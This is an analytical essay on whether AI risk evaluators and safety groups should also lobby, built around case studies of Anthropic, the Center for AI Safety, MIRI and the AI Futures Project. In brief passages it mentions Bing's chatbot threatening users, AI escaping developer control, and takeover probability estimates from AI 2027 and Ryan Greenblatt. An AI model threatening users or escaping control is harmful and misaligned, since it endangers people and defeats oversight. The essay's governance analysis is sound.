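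METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), has a broader test. METR records the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on an assessment, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test could cover a recent job, a job offer or a close friendship. But METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and they may be too generous to colleagues they know well.

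Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the field as a whole. He argues that billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, he notes that Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that helps to fund AVERI. Because of these connections, two evaluators who agree may be less independent of each other than they look. The connections don't show that anyone changed a finding, though, and in a new field the same few people will tend to start most of the organisations.

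Some critics object to evaluators' beliefs as well as their financial interests. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Disclosing jobs and shares doesn't address this complaint, because an evaluator could truthfully answer no to the checklist's question about employment while campaigning to ban the model it was testing.

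Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter standard. The forum took a step in that direction in September 2026 with an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Brundage and a member of METR's policy staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering. Companies could remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. METR's Frontier Risk Report would not have met this condition on removals, because it let companies withhold any confidential information about themselves.

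The letter is advocacy, although it is aimed at companies, not legislators. It also seeks more access and safer funding for the signatories' own field. But evaluators have a good reason to press for such terms together. If three insist on the right to publish and a fourth doesn't, a company can choose the fourth.

Legislation could prevent that by setting the same terms for everyone. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A law could end silent exits and guarantee auditors access, making them less dependent on companies' goodwill. But auditors would still face financial pressure if companies chose and paid them. Brundage also warns that a sudden rise in demand could lead auditors to churn out poor audits for profit, which is one reason he wants a body to check their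 work.

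## What has happened when the same organisation assesses AI risk and lobbies on it?

Organisations that both assess AI risk and lobby on it have faced repeated accusations of bias, but there is little direct evidence that lobbying made people stop believing their findings. The accusations that lasted were mostly about money. Four examples of such organisations are the AI company Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project.

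### Anthropic and the charge of "regulatory capture"

Anthropic tests its own models for dangerous abilities, publishes the results and lobbies for AI laws. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It said that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Anthropic already did much of what the bill required, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had to start from nothing.

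On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

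Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and said his views were close to those of Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that many of Anthropic's customers were start-ups. SB 53's main requirements also applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

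That threshold weakens the claim about start-ups, though a law can still favour one large company over another. Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives for publicising its findings, but did not identify any test result that the company had got wrong. He also had his own reasons to dislike regulation, as an investor in technology companies and an official in a government that opposed state AI laws. He was still making the case in August 2026, when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

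### The warning about Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

The government took the warning seriously, although six months earlier the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of spreading fear. Within days of the warning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of major banks to discuss the danger, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The following week, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei despite Anthropic's dispute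 with the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model.

Others were less impressed. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the announcement fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus can't be dismissed as a competitor or an opponent of regulation, since he has urged Congress to regulate AI. Marcus gave his doubts in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*:

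- Anthropic's test had turned off "sandboxing", a protection that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, so the task was easier than a real attack.
- Models that anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did.
- Mythos was better than other recent models, but only incrementally.

In another article, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. This complaint about evidence was reasonable, and it would have applied equally if Anthropic had never lobbied.

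Some outsiders could evaluate the model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a "step up" over earlier ones and did significantly better in simulated attacks with many steps. In June Epoch AI, which does not recommend policies, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats Anthropic's announcement as two separate claims.

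The claim about exploiting flaws held up well. Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

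Standard security protections were on in one of the tests with a big jump, which partly answers Marcus's first objection. But models only had to run their own code inside the browser's sandbox, not break out of it.

The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a model no better than its predecessors could produce the May figure if companies searched 3.62 times as hard. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch thought Mythos's main advantages here were fewer false alarms overall and better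 judgment about which flaws mattered.

Anthropic had therefore been right about half of its warning but had not shown the other half. Epoch was not fully independent of Anthropic, because it has done paid work for the company and got some of its evidence from it. But Epoch listed the tests and the source of each score, so a sceptic can check the index without trusting either organisation.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of a Mythos-class model, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that the company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. The two-month gap could suggest that the April warning was exaggerated for show, or that the restrictions had given defenders time to prepare. If fear was a marketing strategy, it was risky, because a government that believes a product is dangerous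 can take it off the market. Only days after the release, the June order took two Anthropic models offline to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The order may have had other causes, and Anthropic disagreed with how the government handled it.

### The bill that angered Anthropic's allies

That same month, Anthropic proposed letting governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The rules would apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* explained.

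On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft set a much higher bar, allowing the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

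A regulator could plausibly call the hacking model's 5% chance of a hospital shutdown a significant risk of catastrophe, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

The Commerce Department could block a model only by going to court, so a judge would have to agree. The court would not have to defer to the department or to the outside evaluators who had tested the model, and would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim (2026) set out these objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

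The draft also had weaker rules for evaluators than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and developers could choose and pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

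Anthropic said the draft put its June proposals into legislative language. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to revise it. Cimino also said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering such a weak text as a starting point was itself a bad sign.

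This is better evidence of lost trust than anything Sacks wrote, because some of the critics had been allies. Encode and Anthropic had both supported a Massachusetts AI safety bill whose wording OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The allies lost trust in Anthropic's lobbying but not in its measurements. Hashim used the company's statements about growing danger to argue that the bill was too weak.

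Sacks thought Anthropic exaggerated the danger to get regulation, while the safety advocates thought it was watering down regulation to protect its business. Both suspected that commercial interests were influencing the company. Closing its lobbying office would not remove those interests, because Anthropic would still be testing products it sells.

### The Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan

The Center for AI Safety is a research charity in San Francisco. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, helped create some of the most widely used tests of AI models. A linked lobbying organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the 2024 California safety bill that Bengio also supported. Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication, quoted the fund's policy counsel as saying that the fund existed partly because the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had approached the Center,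 whose staff wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work".

The Pirate Wires article, published on July 19, 2024, also revealed a possible conflict of interest. Hendrycks, who directed a group supporting SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a security company that had launched publicly three days earlier. The bill would have made developers pay for audits, and Gray Swan's tools looked suitable for producing the data auditors would need, so he might have made money if it passed.

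Gray Swan (2024) responded six days later that it had no position on the bill, would never be a compliance auditor and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks gave up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The stake was worth about $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic account. He already advised Elon Musk's xAI on similar terms, for a $1 salary and no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

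The critics had found at least a formal conflict of interest. Gray Swan's promise not to sell audits would have reduced it, but the company could have changed its plans, and stricter safety laws might have increased demand for its other products anyway. Nobody showed that the stake had affected the bill or the Center's research.

Separating the charity from its lobbying arm limited what tax-deductible donations could pay for, but it did not address Hendrycks's personal conflict of interest over Gray Swan. That conflict would have existed if one organisation had done everything, and it would have remained under complete separation. A researcher with shares in a safety company has a financial reason to find AI dangerous, whether or not his colleagues lobby. A rule requiring the Center's leaders to disclose such shares, and to sell them or step aside, would have dealt with the conflict before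 a journalist raised it.

Despite the separation, InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a profile from a conservative research group, classifies the charity itself as an "AI Regulation Advocacy Group".

The accusation did not stop SB 1047 in the legislature, which passed the bill about a month after Hendrycks gave up his stake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from technology companies and investors (Fortune, 2024). His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

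OpenAI and Google had both opposed SB 1047, but they still used the Center's technical work afterwards. In January 2025 the Center and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for AI models, and within months OpenAI and Google were publishing their models' scores on it. However, a test is easier to accept from an opponent than a risk estimate is, because a company can read the questions and run its own models on them. It has no similar way to check a claim that AI might cause human extinction.

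### MIRI's move from research to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did not try to separate risk assessment from advocacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it worked on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI under control. By 2020 it had concluded that its main research programme was not succeeding. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought researchers were extremely unlikely to solve the problem in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

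The campaign brought MIRI's forecast a far larger audience, but sales don't show whether people trusted it. Many machine-learning researchers had doubted MIRI's arguments long before it campaigned, so it had less scientific standing to lose than a body like the UN climate panel.

Yudkowsky had been warning of extinction for many years before MIRI began campaigning, which weakens the common suspicion that he invented the danger to justify the policy. The greater concern is whether MIRI could now change its mind, because campaigning can harden any expert's opinion and MIRI no longer has a large research programme that might produce a reassuring finding.

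### The AI Futures Project, before and after its plan

The AI Futures Project is useful for comparison because it published a forecast without recommendations and followed it 15 months later with a recommendation. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

The forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research and rapidly become superhuman. It has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. The authors wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. They added in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope that the prediction will fulfil itself, but that they themselves were "emphatically" not doing so. A defender of the forecast quotes the footnote in *SE Gyges response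 to AI 2027*, an exchange with a critic.

Some readers did not accept this and treated the story as a recommendation, or as a warning about competition with China. The authors had encouraged this a little by calling the slowdown a "more hopeful" ending. One of them, Thomas Larsen, had worked at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI regulation, so a suspicious reader could find a policy commitment in the authors' biographies.

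The forecast reached a large audience, including Vice President Vance. Although it made no policy recommendation, critics attacked it quickly. *AI Futures Project*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists a City Journal article published one week after the forecast, headlined "Apocalyptic Predictions About AI Aren't Based in Reality".

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan calls on the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the slowdown, the group expected superintelligence in about 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. He told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. But no government had asked for the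 plan, and the group promoted it in interviews, which makes it closer to advocacy than to policy advice.

Early reactions mostly concerned whether the plan could work. Semafor's columnist thought it read a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders setting aside their own interests, but also said it was far from anti-AI propaganda. People who want faster AI progress rejected it. One reader in a discussion titled *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) struggled to see who such documents were for. None of these critics suggested that the group's forecasts had become less believable because it now had a policy.

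Events had probably done more than Plan A to change people's view of the forecasts. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been the team's most likely single year for AI to match human abilities, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over later years, 2027 is her most likely year, but her median is later. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his estimate back. A later check on the forecast, discussed on the blog Second Thoughts, cited the group's own estimate that AI was providing only 17% of the speed-up in work predicted for that point, although the leading companies' revenue had reached 80% of the prediction. These revisions make it difficult to blame any loss of trust on Plan A.

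The plan does give readers a new reason to check the group's numbers, because the people who estimated them also want the plan to succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, says that inspectors would have to find nearly all the world's AI chips, so that neither country could secretly build a dangerous system. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5%, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. If inspectors missed 15% instead, the secret project would have ten times as many chips, and the slowdown might not be safe. The group published long supplements showing its reasoning, which at least lets other researchers test it.

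### Would the critics have listened to a silent assessor?

Separating assessment from advocacy would clearly not have prevented some of these attacks. City Journal rejected AI 2027 when its authors were recommending nothing, and the American commerce secretary accused a government testing institute of "censorship" although it was not campaigning for anything. Opponents of regulation have also made false claims that assessors could not have prevented by keeping quiet. In 2024 some venture capital firms spread a rumour that SB 1047 would send start-up founders to jail, which the Brookings Institution called a misrepresentation. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) describes this rumour, along with allegations by Sacks and an OpenAI executive that some safety groups were serving their own interests or those of their billionaire backers.

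But the loudest critics are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Suppose that 30 of 100 senators would reject any alarming report about AI, 30 would accept it, and 40 would decide based on how much they trusted the source. If an evaluator's lobbying makes 10 of those 40 stop trusting it, the lobbying has done real damage, even if none of the 10 ever says so in public. The complaints would come from the 30 who reject any alarming report, and they would have complained even without the lobbying.

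To detect a loss of trust that officials don't announce, someone would have to ask them whether they trusted an organisation's findings before and after it lobbied, or check whether they stopped using its work. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the four organisations. The closest evidence is the government's response to Mythos, when Bessent and Powell acted on a warning from Anthropic, one of the most politically active AI companies. But the danger was urgent and Anthropic had a model to show them, so an organisation whose only evidence is a forecast might not have got the meeting.

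## Should AI risk researchers advocate more, or less?

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether their field should campaign more. Supporters have good evidence that many policymakers have barely heard the warnings, but that doesn't show that the people who measure the risk should do the lobbying. Opponents fear that politics will distort researchers' judgment, but researchers who keep quiet to protect their access can also mislead people. Both sides can overlook that creating a separate organisation achieves little if the same donors fund the research and the campaign.

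### Are there too few advocates?

In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, tried to count the people working on US AI governance. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He kept the list of names private because many of the organisations prefer a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check his choices.

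The ratio changes somewhat depending on whom he includes:

| Choice | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding his group's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Allowing for researchers' part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

He left out his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. For the last row, he assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals.

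He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, and compared the field to a building site. A site with 1,000 builders benefits from having a surveyor, but a crew of two can't spare one of them to survey full time. The comparison assumes that research exists to make advocacy more effective. But a surveyor might discover that the land floods, and then extra builders would only make the mistake bigger. Similarly, an evaluator might find that the hacking model's safeguards work and that nobody needs to campaign against its release.

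The count is also weak evidence about whether risk assessors should advocate. It covers people who study governance, for example by comparing possible laws, and excludes technical safety researchers. He left out Epoch AI because it mostly predicts facts about what AI can do. Many of the 202.5 could therefore become advocates without anyone doing both risk assessment and advocacy.

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, used the same ratio in 2026 to argue that the field now lacks political will more than research. He would prefer one advocate per researcher, or even three. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy itself, which he called "either a conflict of interest or two years of data". By his figures, only about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI. Fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI raised human extinction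 or a similar danger, although about 7% mentioned some form of losing control. He also cited a count by Corporate Europe Observatory of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and one was with academics.

These numbers suggest that officials rarely hear from people who fear a catastrophe, but they are not evidence that more meetings would change officials' minds. He acknowledged that even ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion researchers have tested, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concluded that advocates must repeat themselves. Four conversations would shift attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations if the effects added up and lasted, but they might not, and ministers' advisers may respond differently from voters.

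The Center for AI Policy's record is hard to judge. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices and got changes into three draft bills. It closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. A former employee admitted that nobody really knew what it had achieved, and blamed hasty hiring, internal disagreements, and donors who set a higher bar for advocacy than for research. The former employee guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million donors spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, but thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. That share has probably risen since, because supporters of stricter rules spent heavily on the 2026 elections. In response to this point, CeSIA's head said that election spending rarely reaches the 100 to 1,000 people he thinks will decide AI policy.

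### Do researchers hide how worried they are?

CeSIA's head also accuses the field, himself included, of self-censorship, and cites Leahy's complaint about the International AI Safety Report as an example. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which he now regrets. In another case, about ten organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but the text didn't name any specific risks because they feared officials would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission.

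Leahy and Gabe call this kind of tactic lying, whatever the intention, because it hides people's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ, is more forgiving. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, and OliviaJ had worked at Leahy's company before moving to Washington. She said the move had made her more sympathetic to people who work with government. But she agreed that they mislead others about what worries them most, and added that their tone misleads too, because someone who talks calmly about AI's "immense potential" and "immense risks" doesn't sound afraid that everyone might die.

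In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that think tanks are this cautious about their respectability because they wrongly assume politicians have already heard the argument about superintelligence and need persuading. He devised a campaign to warn politicians about superintelligence and found that most had never heard the argument.

Caution can still be sensible in a first meeting. An organisation that wants hospitals to improve their computer security doesn't need to mention human extinction, and doing so might end the conversation. CeSIA's head accepts this, and adds that groups known purely for advocacy hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions.

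However, self-censorship is a problem for risk assessment even if researchers should never campaign. If an evaluator privately estimates a 5% chance of a hospital shutdown but writes only about "emerging challenges", a senator can't decide whether the danger justifies a law. The evaluator could fix this by publishing the 5% estimate, with the reasons for it and any doubts about it, without recommending a policy. Even a body with a strictly limited mandate can be blunt about a risk. The case for being frank is therefore much stronger than the case for campaigning, although people calling for more advocacy often argue for both at once.

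### Should company researchers call for a ban?

Some researchers at AI companies privately think that the race to build AI smarter than people could kill everyone, and would prefer a ban. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argue that these researchers should say so publicly, because countries and companies are unlikely to agree to stop unless each knows that others would too. They also think that speaking out is credible because researchers have something to lose by it. When researchers stay silent, outsiders can't tell who joined a company to make it safer and who joined for the salary. Bagiński and Buteau want people in the field to be deeply sceptical of anyone who joins and stays silent.

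Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that he didn't consider a ban politically possible. He thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company, and preferred internal memos. He would be surprised if even 50 company employees spoke out. A co-writer of MIRI's bestseller answered that 12 respected people at a single company could make it easier for others to speak. Another researcher had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and now thought it premature, because early alarms can use up the political will that a later one would need.

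Nanda also said that a company's press office often demands the right to edit a podcast a researcher appears on, and that a researcher who causes trouble may not get permission to do another. He advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back. If six of a company's ten safety researchers think it should delay the hacking model, but only the other four give interviews, the public will hear four experts who see no need for delay and may think the whole team agrees.

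But the remedy could bias researchers' public statements in the opposite direction. If the field distrusts everyone who doesn't call for a ban, some researchers will call for one to keep their friends, and the public will learn less about the risk from their statements. Companies would inform the public better by letting staff state their honest estimates, whether high or low. One OpenAI employee who opposed a ban took roughly this position, defending a colleague's right to argue for one.

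### Can a political movement stay honest?

Habryka argues that people who spend most of their time on political advocacy soon lose the ability to think clearly. He says they are tempted to exaggerate, and each compromise makes the next one easier. He compares this to a thought experiment in which someone pays Gandhi to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. After the first pill, Gandhi has less reason to refuse the second. Habryka expects honest people to leave a movement where this happens, and thinks young people in particular shouldn't spend their first years in the field trying to convince others.

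Supporters of advocacy reply that effective politics doesn't require deception, and that frank campaigners may be more honest than researchers who hide their fears to keep their access to officials. This is a good answer to the worry that campaigners will lie, but a weaker one to the worry that advocacy will distort their judgment, because a campaigner can become more certain than the evidence allows without saying anything she doesn't believe.

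Advocates can also tie a risk to one political party. In 2023 some of them worked closely with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI. President Trump cancelled it in January 2025, and some people in the field think the order turned Republicans against a cause on which they had been fairly neutral. The Center for AI Policy's director thought Republican opposition was shallower than that, but blamed advocates for backing a measure without Republican support. He insisted that any bill he endorsed have sponsors from both parties. The experiments on trust give a good reason to follow this rule, because taking a party's side did far more damage than supporting a policy. However, the rule also lets either party block progress by refusing to sponsor anything.

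A member of the LessWrong team has proposed a political coalition meant to avoid these dangers. Some members would persuade people to donate and vote, while others would investigate the candidates, for example by checking whether they had ever stood by a principle to their own disadvantage. The investigators would share their findings privately during a campaign and publish them afterwards, separating what they had seen from what they had inferred. They would work as individuals, because colleagues tend to protect one another's reputations. People could also bet on whether candidates would keep their promises.

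Readers of the proposal asked who would investigate the investigators. Its author hoped that other people would check the published reports, but worried that even fact-checking organisations can become partisan. His plan would separate assessment from advocacy within a single movement, so the investigators would still share goals, friends and probably donors with the advocates. They might therefore hesitate to report that a popular candidate was dishonest.

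### What if separate organisations share donors and friends?

Legally separate organisations can have the same problem. Coefficient Giving supports both Epoch AI and AVERI. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also recommended a significant donation to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group that was among those behind the September 2026 letter to the Senate.

A common donor matters most when an organisation can't easily replace it. Suppose a foundation provides $4 million of an evaluator's $5 million budget and also funds the campaign to pass the outside-test bill. If the evaluator cuts its estimate of the hacking risk from 5% to 1%, the campaign loses its best argument, and the evaluator's staff may fear losing the $4 million even if the foundation never complains. Suppose a second evaluator has endorsed the bill but has 20 unrelated donors who each give $250,000, so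 it would keep 95% of its budget if any one of them left. The second evaluator may find it easier to publish the lower estimate, even though it is less separated from advocacy than the first.

It is hard to say how concentrated funding is across the field, because some donors don't publish all their grants. A former Center for AI Policy employee looked at the public records of seven AI safety funders and found that only three listed donations to lobbying organisations. Tax rules push risk research and advocacy towards different donors to some extent, because many foundations can't give to a 501(c)(4), but a wealthy individual can fund both.

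Shared donors can discourage advocacy as well as encourage it. After the Center for AI Policy closed, one commenter suspected that donors with ties to AI companies were reluctant to fund groups that put pressure on those companies, and noted that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy's leaders were sincere but suspected a subtle bias. Another commenter pointed out that most other large funders hadn't supported the center either, which makes this explanation less convincing.

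The field is also small enough that the same people are involved in both risk assessment and advocacy. The head of CeSIA founded a training programme with about 400 alumni, and says that roughly 150 of them now work at places like the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. He also relied on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of how much political will could reduce the chance of AI taking over. Greenblatt first put that chance at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% with a strong international agreement. He was also on the team that published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends such an agreement.

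Greenblatt's revised estimates are a reason not to assume that these ties bias risk assessment. He later raised the 7% to about 19%, which meant an agreement would reduce risk by an estimated 58% instead of 84%. If he had been adjusting his estimates to promote the plan, he probably wouldn't have made it look less effective.

Undisclosed ties could do more damage. Habryka has warned of a reaction like McCarthyism if outsiders suddenly notice how much influence one close-knit group has gained in the American and British governments. If that happened, a campaign group and an evaluator that each claimed to be independent would look worse for never having disclosed their common donor.

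### How much evidence should come first?

Some of the pressure on AI researchers to stay out of politics comes from people who want stronger evidence before governments act. Transformer noted that calls for "evidence-based" policy multiplied during the fight over SB 1047, and that many came from critics of the bill who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that such demands can serve as an excuse for delay, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuel companies. AI companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

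Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce more evidence. They list 15 such measures. They also call the harm from making the wrong companies register "practically negligible", a judgment some of those companies might dispute.

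Casper and colleagues' main example of a call for more evidence was a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others asked for a high standard of evidence before governments made major commitments. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the article hadn't disclosed. When Bommasani and a larger group published a new version in 2025, they listed many of their company ties, cited this criticism and acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They wanted credible evidence that was useful for making decisions, particularly about how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They also recommended testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers, so the two sides now support several of the same measures.

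Laws of this kind are the easiest for an assessor to support without compromising its findings, for the same reason that AVERI can campaign for audits whatever the results. An evaluator that campaigned to keep the hacking model off the market would find it much more awkward to lower its estimate of the risk. But evaluators stand to gain from process rules, because compulsory testing would bring them work.

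In *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, Stadelmann, a professor of AI at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, doubts that most people who assess AI risk are weighing evidence at all. He argues that their views mainly reflect their worldviews, meaning what they already thought likely or desirable. He then assesses ten risks, starting from the view that AI is a normal technology. He dismisses existential risk as "purely hypothetical", worries much more about people becoming dependent on AI, and recommends teaching schoolchildren about human dignity. Someone who expected AI to overtake people soon would probably have ranked the risks very differently, so his own assessment has the problem he describes.

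If Stadelmann is even partly right, two evaluators with no lobbyists and no donors in common could still report risks of 5% and 0.1% for the same model, because one expects AI to keep improving quickly and the other expects it to stall. Separating them further from campaigners would not narrow that gap. They could learn more by each predicting what AI will be able to do in a year and then checking whose prediction was closer.
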